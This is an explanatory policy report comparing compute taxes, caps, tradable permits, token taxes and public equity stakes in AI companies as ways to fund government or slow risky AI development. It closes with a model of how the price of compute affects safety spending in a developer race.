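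A fixed number would soon be out of date, so the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would also let an international agency lower its limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests adjusting the threshold when a new model matches the performance of earlier ones with less compute.

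Scher and colleagues doubt that lowering the limit would be enough. If training methods kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and inspectors could hardly monitor them all. Their draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. A charge on compute would face the same problem. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty.

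### Why permits suit carbon better than compute

Tradable permits combine a limit with a price. The government fixes a total, divides it into permits and lets companies trade them. Suppose two developers may each use 15 units, and the next unit is worth $800m to one and $200m to the other. If the first buys three units from the second at $500m each, the total stays at 30 and the companies together gain $900m.

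With carbon, such a trade does no extra damage, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. But Calero notes that a FLOP used for frontier research is not interchangeable with one used at a startup. Trading moves compute to whoever will pay most for it, often a leading developer. If the danger comes from the largest project, a trade that takes two developers from 15 units each to 18 and 12 makes the world less safe, even though the total has not changed.

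A regulator could set exchange rates for permits, for example by making a frontier developer surrender three permits for every one it buys from a startup. But *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's model, finds that limits without trading can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are imperfect substitutes, even if the exchange rates are based on the goods' expected marginal benefits.

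*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes permits to make AI more efficient, with the goals of cutting emissions and helping academics and small companies compete. The permits cover only the compute that serves customers, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that limiting development would damage research. A developer could train a model of any size without a permit.

Their scheme may not even fix a total. Each company's free allowance is its own output in FLOP, multiplied by a benchmark for power per FLOP and an adjustment factor. Efficient companies have permits left over to sell, but a company that doubles its output eventually gets twice the allowance. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company uses

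x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

In the model, a developer's compute use in FLOP a year depends on its cost per FLOP, the permit price and k, which describes how quickly performance improves with compute. It does not depend on the allowance. Only the permit price reduces use, and the model takes that price as given instead of deriving it from a limited supply. If k is 1 and the permit price equals the cost per FLOP, use falls by 29%, as it would under a tax of the same amount. The modelled scheme therefore works like a charge with a rebate.

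### What limits cost

A limit without trading gives every company the same allowance, or one that officials choose, regardless of what each could do with it. In the example of the two developers, by contrast, a charge of $500m a unit would produce the same $900m gain as permit trading and concentrate compute in the same way.

A charge also raises money. At $500m a unit, a company that uses 15 units pays $7.5bn a year, which a government could spend on preparing for AI's effects. Faivre and Cen note that such revenue can help address a harm even when the tax doesn't make companies bear the harm's full cost. A limit raises nothing unless the government sells permits, and Bornstein and Bedi would give permits away so that companies don't move abroad. A limit on chip holdings could cost public money. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might have to take private chips for public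 use under eminent domain and compensate the owners.

The most serious worry is that officials will set the limit far too low. Calero warns that an overly strict limit might "decimate the industry", while a loose one might do little until companies reach it. Suppose officials choose a limit of five units instead of 15 in the example with gently rising harm. On the regulator's best guess, the company loses $10bn a year to spare everyone else $4bn of harm. A charge caps this kind of loss, because a company charged $500m a unit won't give up any unit worth more than $500m to it.

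Scher and colleagues accept heavy costs to industry and financial markets. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable, and that setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low. Governments can raise a limit that proves too strict, but they can't undo extinction. The argument is much weaker for harms such as unemployment, where a government that sets a charge too low can raise it the next year.

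## The case against taxing compute

Charges and limits are worth considering only if some compute is better left unused. Several economists and think tanks doubt this, at least for compute in general, because taxing it would make useful work more expensive along with anything dangerous. Most of them are arguing against a tax meant to raise money or protect jobs, so only some of their objections apply to a levy meant to reduce danger.

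### A tax on everything that uses chips

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI already helps with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). A tax on all computing power would slow that work too. "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" he asked, in a remark Albrecht quotes. Albrecht adds medical imaging and logistics to the list and calls a compute tax "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual standards of public finance.

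Ostertag, who wrote ITIF's case against the tax, is most concerned about growth. Official projections put American labour productivity growth at 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, whereas in the 1960s it often exceeded 3%. Ostertag expects AI to close part of that gap and fears that a tax would discourage firms, especially small ones, from adopting it.

In Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, Gulker compares the proposal to taxes on cigarettes and carbon, which are meant to reduce smoking and pollution. Gulker argues that computing is not a vice, and that using less of it across the board would do far more harm than good because people keep building new inventions on top of AI. Gulker weighs those benefits against lost jobs and social disruption, but not against catastrophe.

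Albrecht also objects that data centres are capital, so a tax aimed at their owners ends up falling on workers. Investors can put their money elsewhere, and they build fewer data centres if a tax lowers the return. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn lower wages.

He adds that the cost would compound along the supply chain, as he says a 10% tariff on car parts becomes a 30% tax on the finished car. This seems overstated for a tax charged only once. If compute makes up 5% of a drug company's costs, a 20% tax on compute raises the company's total costs by 1%.

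### Why tax theory favours taxing the final product

Albrecht's main argument rests on a theorem from Diamond and Mirrlees's 1971 paper, *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*. They asked how a government should raise and redistribute money if it can't bill each person a fixed sum. They concluded that it should tax what consumers buy but not what firms buy from one another. The economy then has production efficiency, meaning no rearrangement of inputs could produce more of one good without producing less of another.

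Suppose a company sells genetic tests to households and can analyse a batch with either $100 of compute or $110 of laboratory work. A 20% tax on compute raises its cost to $120, so the company switches to the laboratory and, in a competitive market, charges $110. The government collects nothing, and the analysis uses $10 more of society's resources than necessary. If the government had instead taxed the finished tests at $10 a batch, households would still have paid $110, but the company would have kept using compute and the government would have collected $10.

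The general proof separates the prices that consumers pay, q, from the prices that firms face. Taxes make up the difference, so the government can choose the two independently. If V(q) is social welfare at consumer prices q, and X(q) is everything that people demand at those prices, the government's problem is to

maximise V(q), provided that the economy can produce X(q)

Suppose the best tax system wasted some productive capacity. The government could then slightly cut the price of something that households buy but never sell, such as electricity. This would make some people better off and nobody worse off, and demand would change so little that the economy could still meet it. The system could therefore be improved, which contradicts the assumption that it was the best. The best tax system must waste no productive capacity, so it excludes taxes on inputs, which cause waste.

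The proof needs strong assumptions. Firms must be too small to influence prices, and they must either earn no pure profit or have all of it taxed away. The government must be able to tax every final good at any rate. Production must also not directly harm consumers.

Some of these assumptions fit AI badly. A few companies dominate the field and may earn more than it takes to get them to invest, although that is a better reason to tax their excess profits than to tax their chips. Diamond and Mirrlees cautioned, in a passage quoted in *Optimal Tax with Costly Admin*, that their theory applies less directly to policy because it leaves out the difficulties of administration. *Optimal Inefficient Production* (Jacobs, 2015) finds that the theorem generally fails when individuals have their own production technologies, because the government should then put higher taxes on the goods that the most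 able people are best at producing.

For a safety levy, the assumption about harm matters most. If training a model endangers other people, the company is already using too much compute, and a corrective tax reduces waste instead of causing it. The theorem is a good reason not to tax compute for revenue, but it does not show that governments should leave harmful uses untaxed.

### What a 20% tax would lose

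Economists call the waste from a tax its deadweight loss. It is the value of the purchases that the tax prevents, minus what it would have cost to supply them. Suppose companies spend $100bn a year on compute and their demand has an elasticity of 1, so a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by about 1%. A 20% tax then cuts purchases by about $20bn. The first purchases that companies give up were worth barely more than their price, and the last were worth almost 20% more. On average they were worth 10% more, so the loss is 10% of $20bn, or $2bn. The general formula is

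loss ≈ ½ × elasticity × (tax rate)² × spending

The government also collects 20% of the remaining $80bn, but that $16bn changes hands and is not lost.

| Tax rate | Fall in purchases | Revenue | Loss | Loss per dollar raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10bn | $9bn | $0.5bn | 6 cents |
| 20% | $20bn | $16bn | $2bn | 13 cents |
| 40% | $40bn | $24bn | $8bn | 33 cents |

Albrecht dislikes taxes on narrow bases because they need a high rate to raise much money, and doubling the rate quadruples the economic loss.

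A tiered levy causes a further loss by directing chips to companies that earn less from them. Under the invented schedule's yearly rates of 2% and 10%, a developer in the top band would turn down a chip that earned 8% of its price each year after all other costs, while a smaller developer would buy one that earned only 3%. This is the kind of waste that Diamond and Mirrlees wanted to avoid, and it is worth accepting only if a chip is more dangerous in the larger developer's hands.

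These sums also leave out any benefits to people who neither buy nor sell compute. Albrecht suggests two: chipmakers may learn from experience how to make chips more cheaply, and AI, like electricity, may lead to inventions whose value its makers never capture. If such benefits outweigh the harms, the best policy is to subsidize compute. But Albrecht doubts that anyone knows how to design such a subsidy. He suspects that Nvidia may already capture most of the gains from learning, and he distrusts arguments from externalities in general, since people can use them to claim either that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone.

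### The ten-cent reply

Someone who supports the tax for safety reasons can accept this arithmetic and add the harm avoided. If each dollar of compute forgone would have done 10 cents of harm to others, the 20% tax prevents $2bn of harm and breaks even. At 20 cents of harm per dollar, it prevents $4bn and leaves society $2bn better off. If each dollar would also have brought others 5 cents of benefit, the harm has to reach 15 cents before the tax breaks even.

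A tax whose losses equal the harm it prevents is still too high. If each dollar spent on compute causes 10 cents of harm, a 10% tax would prevent $1bn of harm at a loss of $500m. That is a net gain of $500m, compared with none from the 20% tax.

Nobody has measured that harm. In the earlier invented example, where a disaster costs everyone else $30tn, the 20% tax breaks even if forgoing $20bn of compute lowers the chance of disaster by one in 15,000. Records of past accidents can't confirm or rule out a change that small. Neither critics who argue from efficiency nor supporters of a safety charge can therefore show whether it would pay for itself.

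Restrepo's objection also has some force against a safety charge, because the 10 cents is an average over all the compute forgone. Suppose three quarters of the $20bn would have gone to harmless work such as drug discovery. The other quarter would then have to do 40 cents of harm per dollar for the tax to break even. This is a good argument for a narrower charge, such as Calero's tax on research compute, which most drug companies would not pay.

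In Estonia, the AI professors Meelis Kull and Tanel Tammet want to slow the most capable systems without restricting wider use of AI, according to Äripäev's *Eesti teadlased* (2026). Tammet proposes a tax on AI chips. But the most capable systems and ordinary applications can use the same chips, so the tax would need some way to spare chips in ordinary use.

### When Korinek and Lockwood would tax compute

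Gulker and Albrecht both cite Korinek and Lockwood's warning that taxing compute would be "like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". That warning is about the near future. In their full paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood divide the economic effects of AI into two stages and give different advice for each.

In the first stage, human work loses importance but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments can then raise money by taxing consumption, which reaches people whether they live on wages or on existing wealth and does not discourage investment. A compute tax is only a fallback in case governments cannot tax consumption enough.

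In the second stage, AI systems operate independently, produce most of the value and use a growing share of it for their own purposes. A consumption tax collects little from a system that puts its earnings into more data centres, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax its capital directly, including its compute. They treat this as a harvesting problem, in which taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. The best rate is about 11% if they change their assumptions about people's preferences and AI capital can grow by 20% a year.

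Korinek and Lockwood advise that a compute tax should exempt AI development and fall on independent AI systems. A safety levy would do almost the opposite, since it would target development and would have to begin before such systems exist. Korinek and Lockwood say in a footnote that they do not analyse taxes meant to correct harms from AI development, including existential risks, though they list taxing harm to others among the standard lessons of tax theory. Their work therefore counts against taxing compute for revenue in the near term, but it leaves the case for a safety charge open.

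Korinek and Lockwood also describe an exception to production efficiency, from Korinek's work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. When redistributing income is costly, taxing technologies that replace workers can be worthwhile because it steers companies towards tools that make workers more productive. Korinek and Lockwood write that similar reasoning applies to compute taxes. The exception no longer applies once labour has lost most of its value.

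Korinek was an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council when the summary appeared. He and Lockwood say that the company had no input into the analysis.

### Taxing tokens at the point of sale

The main alternative to a compute tax is a tax on the tokens that AI companies sell. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a percentage to the bill. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe 10 cents on $1 of tokens. The country where the customer is billed would collect the money, so countries with no AI companies would benefit too. Sales to other businesses would be exempt, as would AI companies with revenue below some threshold. The tax is meant to replace lost tax revenue and protect living standards.

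Cloud companies would check the token counts for the government, first by trying to verify them from outside the model. If a company couldn't verify a count that way, it would apply a standard charge based on typical use. If that also failed, auditors would inspect how the model generated its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods are unsolved problems, so for now every check would require this intrusive inspection.

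Some critics of compute taxes prefer tokens to FLOP as a measure of the work that AI takes over from people. If a developer improves its model so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens of code with half the compute, a tax on FLOP falls by half even though the code replaces just as much human work, while a token tax stays the same. But tokens are a poor basis for a safety charge, because token sales don't measure how much research a company is doing or how dangerous its next model might be.

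Like any tax on output, a token tax applies to the use of AI models, not their development. A developer whose models write code and run experiments for its next model would owe nothing for that work, because it involves no sale of tokens. Irwin and colleagues limit the tax to final consumption partly to avoid distorting AI development. They consider it an unsolved problem that companies running open models on their own chips would also escape the tax, and they leave the size of the deadweight loss for others to model.

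*Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, a blog post by thezvi from the days of GPT-4, argues that a charge on use could even encourage more dangerous models. It responds to a proposal to charge a fee each time a program calls a language model. A flat fee of 10 cents would make a one-cent call 11 times as expensive but raise the price of a $1 call by only 10%. Developers would then have a reason to train larger models that do more with each call. A percentage charge like that of Irwin and colleagues avoids this problem. The post recommends taxing training runs instead, at rates that rise faster than the size of the run.

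### Which objections also defeat a safety charge

Albrecht also quotes Korinek as saying that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money". The $16bn in the worked example is about $47 a year for each of 340 million Americans, far too little for a basic income. This is a serious objection to a tax meant to raise revenue, but a charge meant to improve safety could succeed even if it raised nothing.

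Ostertag's doubts about shrinking tax revenue and mass unemployment don't bear on a safety charge either. ITIF calculates that labour's share of national income, at about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Even if that is right, a new model could still be dangerous. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggests that governments first fix a tax code that favours machines over workers, but that would address job losses, not safety.

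The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* objects that a compute tax discourages the training that makes models better, though a safety charge is meant to do this. The article also points out that the tax base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. As a result, a tax meant to raise revenue collects less, and a safety charge becomes weaker because developers can reach the same dangerous capability while paying less.

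Relocation may be a worse problem for a safety charge, since a model trained abroad can do the same harm. Albrecht's objection applies to both: companies would relabel their work to avoid a narrow definition of taxable compute, while a broad definition would tax everything with a processor. Relabeling also makes Restrepo's objection harder to meet, because exempting drug discovery would give an AI developer a reason to report its own research as drug discovery.

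## The case for taxing AI companies in shares

Restrepo feared that a compute tax would make drug discovery and weather forecasting more expensive. A tax that AI companies pay in their own shares would not change the price of computing. The company creates new shares and gives them to the government in place of cash, making the government a part-owner. The existing owners bear the cost, because each of their shares then represents a smaller part of the company, an effect known as dilution.

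Supporters mostly want such a tax for reasons other than safety. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz hope the tax would make up for unlicensed use of copyrighted work, lost jobs, discrimination and concentrated wealth. Sanders argues that AI's value comes from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own part of it. But he also wants Americans to be able to "slow it down", according to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

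### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in the Senate on 18 June 2026. According to Roll Call (2026), it is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The bill would tax any company whose AI business has gross receipts (roughly, sales before costs) of more than $200m a year. AI business covers data centres, chips and other AI hardware, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust the operations threshold each year as training methods improve. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, the tax would probably reach Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

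A company that owes the tax would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own half of the total afterwards. If it had 100m shares, it would issue another 100m. Whenever it later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number, so that the Treasury still owned half. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI business, and only the new AI company would owe the tax.

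The shares would go into a fund run by seven commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The commissioners would vote the shares and place as many representatives on each company's board as those votes allow. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs, on payments to the public and on needs such as health care and housing. Sanders's office values the fund at $7tn, so 5% would be $350bn, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. It is less clear where the cash would come from, because the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares, and companies that make no profit seldom pay dividends.

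### Smaller stakes and wider bases

Bearer-Friend and Polcz want a one-time tax that gives the public some influence over AI companies but not control. They leave the rate to politicians, who would have to weigh public influence and compensation against the loss of private investment. Small companies could be exempt, and large suppliers such as chipmakers could have to pay if enough of their revenue comes from AI companies.

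Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a broader tax base for his American Equity Fund. According to the notes on his essay in Scrapbox's *Moore's Law for Everything*, every company above a certain size in any industry would pay 2.5% of its market value in shares each year, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of private land in dollars. If the fund kept all the shares it received, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28. Bearer-Friend and Polcz prefer a single payment because a yearly tax in shares would keep increasing the fund's stake.

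In July 2026 OpenAI suggested a voluntary version, in which it and other AI developers would each give the government a 5% stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value 5% of six leading companies at about $800bn.

| Proposal | Who pays | Public stake |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | AI businesses with receipts above $200m | 50%, maintained on later share issues |
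| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | Generative AI companies | Less than a controlling stake, taken once |
| Altman's American Equity Fund | All companies above a certain size | 2.5% a year |
| OpenAI's offer | AI developers that volunteer | 5%, given once |

Companies would probably challenge a compulsory version of the tax as a taking of property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones without confiscating them. They also cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax paid in oyster shells. They think the hardest legal question is whether shares are interchangeable enough to resemble cash, and no court has settled it.

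### What a later share sale would cost

Suppose a developer is worth $90bn, the Treasury owns half, and the company sells $10bn of new shares to buy chips. If the chips are worth what they cost, the company is worth $100bn afterwards. The new investors need a tenth of the company for their stake to be worth what they paid. Under Sanders's bill, the Treasury must then receive another tenth.

| Owner | Before the sale | After, without the matching rule | After, with the matching rule |
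|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier private owners | $45bn | $45bn | $40bn |
| Treasury | $45bn | $45bn | $50bn |
| New investors | nothing | $10bn | $10bn |

The new investors lose nothing, because they pay less for each share. The earlier private owners lose $5bn to the Treasury. For them to break even, the chips would have to add $20bn to the company's value, since they keep half of whatever the chips add and must give $10bn of it to the new investors. In general, if the Treasury keeps a share s of the company and the company raises K by selling shares, the money must add at least

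K / (1 − s)

Without a public stake, the chips would have to add only $10bn. The matching rule therefore works like a 100% tax on chips when a company pays for expansion with new shares, compared with 30% over five years at the top rate in the invented schedule. If the government held 5% and received matching shares to keep its stake at that level, the chips would have to add about $10.5bn.

The rule does not discourage a developer from buying chips with its earnings or with loans. If it spends $10bn of its profits, the Treasury already owns half of that money, so private owners bear half the cost and receive half the gain. The chips therefore need to add only $10bn in value to justify the purchase, as they would without the tax. Loans work the same way because the Treasury, as a shareholder, bears half the cost of repayment. The tax would therefore mostly slow developers that depend on new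 investors, while profitable ones could keep expanding.

Separating AI from other businesses could slow some of the richest companies more than the tax itself would. Google could no longer own an AI developer and pay for the developer's chips with advertising profits. Google's advertising business could at most lend to the new company or buy its services.

Sanders's matching rule would also double the cost of paying employees in shares. A developer that gives a researcher $1m of shares would have to give the Treasury another $1m, even if the researcher works on safety. A developer that expects its next model to be worth ten times what it cost would still build it.

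The initial tax has less effect on an established developer's next purchase, because its owners have lost half the company whether or not it expands. But investors in a start-up would expect to lose half their stake if it succeeds, so they would pay less for its shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect dilution to reduce investment and delay AI progress. They consider this a drawback, though a small one compared with the harms of AI, but someone who wants slower scaling would see it as a benefit.

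A small voluntary stake might make fundraising easier. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* suggests that a company with the public as a shareholder becomes harder to attack or tax heavily, which could support its valuation. If so, OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake could speed up scaling.

### A threshold without tiers

Sanders's $200m threshold is a notch, meaning that a company that crosses it owes the full tax at once. Suppose a company with exactly $200m of receipts is worth $4bn. It owes nothing, but one more dollar of sales would cost its owners half the company, or $2bn. This gives them a strong reason to limit sales but no reason to limit training. Like a token tax, the bill would collect nothing from a developer still training its first model. For a developer far above the threshold, the public stake is 50% whether it trains its next model with 10²⁶ or 10²⁸ FLOP.

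A graduated version could take 50% only on the part of receipts above $200m:

stake = 50% × (receipts − $200m) / receipts

The public would own nothing at $200m in sales, 10% at $250m and 45% at $2bn, and the company would issue more shares to the Treasury as it grew. This removes the jump but still bases the stake on sales rather than danger. Bearer-Friend and Polcz allow for graduated rates that depend on a company's activities, so the stake could instead rise with the compute used to train its largest model.

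Tying the stake to compute would charge companies different amounts for models of the same size. Suppose the stake rises by five percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute. A company worth $1.4tn would owe about $70bn in shares for its next tenfold increase, while a company worth $50bn would owe $2.5bn for a model of the same size. That difference would not reflect how dangerous the model is. The charge would also rise and fall with the share price, so a levy based on equity would seldom match the harm it is meant to correct.

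### What the votes could do

Votes could influence a developer's behavior in ways that a levy on hardware can't. Public directors could treat a careful developer differently from a careless one of the same size. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that owners have direct access to information and can act before a harm occurs. For example, a director might insist that outsiders review the safety of a large training run before it begins.

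The Sanders bill directs its board representatives to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and allows them to do so even when it costs shareholders money. But these goals can conflict, and the bill does not give safety priority. The commissioners would have only half the votes. They would usually prevail if some private shareholders did not vote, but they could not pass a resolution if all the other shareholders opposed it.

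In principle, a fund that owned half of every developer would have less reason to join a race. Suppose one company spends $5bn to take $8bn of business from a rival. The company comes out $3bn ahead, and its private owners benefit. A fund that owns half of each company gains $1.5bn on the first and loses $4bn on the second, so it would prefer that neither raced. It would still gain if the whole industry grew.

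Sanders's commissioners might not be able to act on that preference. The bill forbids them to use their votes in ways that coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies, and a joint slowdown could well count as coordination. The American Action Forum argues, by contrast, that representatives with identical goals on every board could produce widespread coordination despite the ban, and it doubts that anyone could enforce it. If the ban works, the fund can slow one developer but may be unable to coordinate a slowdown among all of them.

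The tax could also weaken existing safeguards, because the Treasury would receive half of every class of shares. If a developer has reserved a special class for trustees who are meant to put safety above profit, the Treasury would hold as many votes in that class as the trustees.

A public stake without votes or board seats could not do any of this. The American government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel came with no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Trump recently pointed to that deal when an interviewer asked him about OpenAI and Anthropic.

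### When the regulator is also an owner

Senator Angus King of Maine objects that public ownership would create a "built-in conflict of interest". He asks whether a government would pass a regulation that might reduce the profits of a company it partly owns (Chalfant 2026, in *Debatable*). The problem is already more than hypothetical, since Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's 5% offer came days after Washington had delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation.

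The federal government already has an interest in corporate profits, because it collects 21 cents in tax on each extra dollar of taxable profit. If it also owned 5% of a company, its share of that dollar would rise to about 25 cents, and if it owned half, to 60.5 cents. Governments tax cigarettes and still restrict them, so an interest in revenue does not rule out strict regulation, but Sanders's bill would make that interest much larger.

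It would also give voters a direct interest in the share price. If a safety rule reduced the fund's value by a tenth, the yearly amount available would fall by about $100 a person. People would notice the smaller payment but not the disaster that the rule had prevented. Regulators should consider what their rules cost companies anyway, but the payments would give politicians a reason to weigh those costs more heavily than a small chance of catastrophe.

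Reboot counts this shared interest as an advantage in an earlier argument for equity taxes. Companies would have less reason to hide profits, because investors and the public would both want the share price to rise. That makes an equity tax better suited to sharing wealth than to slowing growth.

Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have a reason to make sure the companies never fail. The bill partly addresses this by forbidding the fund to rescue an insolvent company, though Congress could still use other money for a rescue. It also requires commissioners to sell their own AI shares and allows the president to remove them only for cause. Those rules make the commissioners more independent, but they don't remove the conflict of interest for Congress, which writes AI law and decides how to spend the payments.

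Sanders has since also proposed limiting AI development directly. In September he and Casar announced plans for a bill that would ban AI systems more intelligent than humans and pause advanced development until a new agency sets safety rules, according to Blaze Media's *Bern notice*. That bill could slow development even if investors still wanted AI companies' shares. But if Congress passed both bills, the new agency would be restricting companies whose profits help pay for the public's yearly cheques.

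## Whether dearer compute makes developers safer

Supporters of a levy mostly assume that the world is safer if developers buy less compute. But a levy also raises the cost of safety work, because developers need compute to test models and study how they fail. A developer in a close race may cut that work. Companies that delay a model for extra testing already risk losing market share to less careful rivals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

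*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects safety in such a race. In their model, the effect depends mainly on how much harder systems become to keep safe as they grow more capable.

### A race with two uses for compute

Each developer in the model buys compute at a price r per unit and splits it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). Its performance is

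p = B · Xp^β

B is the developer's productivity at this research, and β is how strongly performance responds to compute. If β is 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the performance. Its safety is

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

A and α play the same role for safety that B and β play for performance. θ (theta) measures how much performance reduces safety. If θ is 1, a developer that doubles its performance halves its safety unless it spends more on safety work. If θ is zero, a stronger system is no harder to keep safe. θ could be negative if only safe products perform well, as may be true of self-driving cars.

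The quantity s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

The developers compete for one prize, worth 1. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance, so a developer with twice its only rival's performance wins two thirds of the time. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer also loses an amount d. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause the disaster, whether or not it wins. The chance that nobody does, σ (sigma), is then the product of their separate chances, so two developers at 90% each give 81%. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster. Each developer in the main version chooses Xs and Xp to maximise

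σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

A developer's spending on performance lowers its rivals' chances of winning, while its spending on safety protects them as well as the developer itself. Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own choice.

### When a higher price helps

Claim 1 of the paper is that when the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely if and only if

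θ > α/β

One sentence in the paper's introduction states this condition the other way round. The formal claim, the abstract and Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, all state it as it is given here.

Substituting the formula for p into the formula for s shows why the condition takes this form. Safety is then proportional to Xs^α · Xp^(−θβ), so if a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer halves its compute for both purposes. If θ is 1.5, its odds of safety rise by about 19%, because the benefit of having a weaker system that is easier to keep safe outweighs the loss of safety work. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 16%.

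That calculation illustrates returns to scale but does not give the equilibrium, because developers also change how they split their compute. To see how much this matters, suppose two identical developers each start with odds of 9, d is 0.5, and the price of compute doubles. Solving the model with these invented values gives the following results.

| | θ = 1.5 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's odds of safety at the old price | 9.0 | 9.0 |
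| Odds if both uses of compute simply halve | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| Odds in equilibrium at the doubled price | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Chance of disaster at the old price | 19% | 19% |
| Chance of disaster at the doubled price | 17.9% | 21.0% |

When θ is 1.5, doubling the price of compute cuts developers' total use by about half, but the share they devote to safety falls from 50% to 46%. Their systems are already safer, so they gain less from another unit of safety work and put relatively more into winning. When θ is 0.5, doubling the price increases the danger, and they respond by raising safety's share from 33% to 36%. In both cases this adjustment weakens the effect of the higher price, and the risk changes by only one or two percentage points. Other starting values would change the size of the effect, but its direction would still depend on θ.

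### How safety scales with compute

Whether a levy helps therefore depends on numbers that researchers would have to measure. They know a good deal about β, because many experiments have found that neural network performance follows a power law in compute, as the model assumes. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied safety far less. They cite two papers from Anthropic researchers, Askell and colleagues (2021) and Bai and colleagues (2022), as evidence that safety also follows a power law on some benchmarks.

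Bai and colleagues found that models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve at similar rates as they get larger. Jensen and colleagues mention this as a possible case in which cheaper compute would improve safety. But the comparison used the number of parameters, which is only correlated with compute. Harmless answers from a chatbot are also weak evidence of how hard it would be to control a much more capable system, which is what θ depends on.

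The kind of safety work matters too. If progress depends mostly on people thinking carefully for a long time, α is small and more expensive compute helps at almost any positive θ. With β at 0.5 and α at 0.1, θ needs to exceed only 0.2. If safety work consists mainly of large experiments, α might be 0.8, and with β still at 0.5, θ would have to exceed 1.6. Calero expects better AI to make safety research more productive, which implies a lower θ and weakens the case for making compute expensive.

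Later models have had to assume an answer. In the racing version of Gan's 18-month scenario, half of what developers normally learn about safety requires no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the fraction of compute they give to safety, so quadrupling that fraction makes learning 1.5 times as fast. Because the total amount of compute doesn't matter, a developer that lost half of its chips would learn about safety as quickly as before if it still gave safety the same fraction. Slower development then gives safety researchers more time without slowing their work, which makes restraint look better than it would in a model where safety research needs many chips.

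### Charging some developers more than others

A tiered levy raises the price more for some developers than for others. Jensen and colleagues also examine what happens when rivals pay different prices, though they write about subsidies instead of taxes.

Claim 2 is that giving one developer, but not its rivals, a large enough discount on compute makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily low. Rivals can hardly compete with a developer whose compute is nearly free, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. The result requires that disaster harms developers (d is above zero) and that the prize is fixed. It does not strictly hold if developers also value reaching advanced AI sooner for its own sake. Unless θ is low, a modest discount increases the danger, and safety improves only once the discount is large.

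Claim 3 concerns a developer that is better than its rival at turning compute into performance. In the paper's illustration, it is twice as productive, and a discount halves the price of compute for the developer that receives it. When θ is high, both developers are reluctant to spend on safety. A discount for the leader widens its lead and relieves some of the pressure on it, while a discount for the laggard narrows the gap and encourages both to neglect safety. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, giving the laggard the discount is safer, because a developer that falls too far behind neglects safety to catch up.

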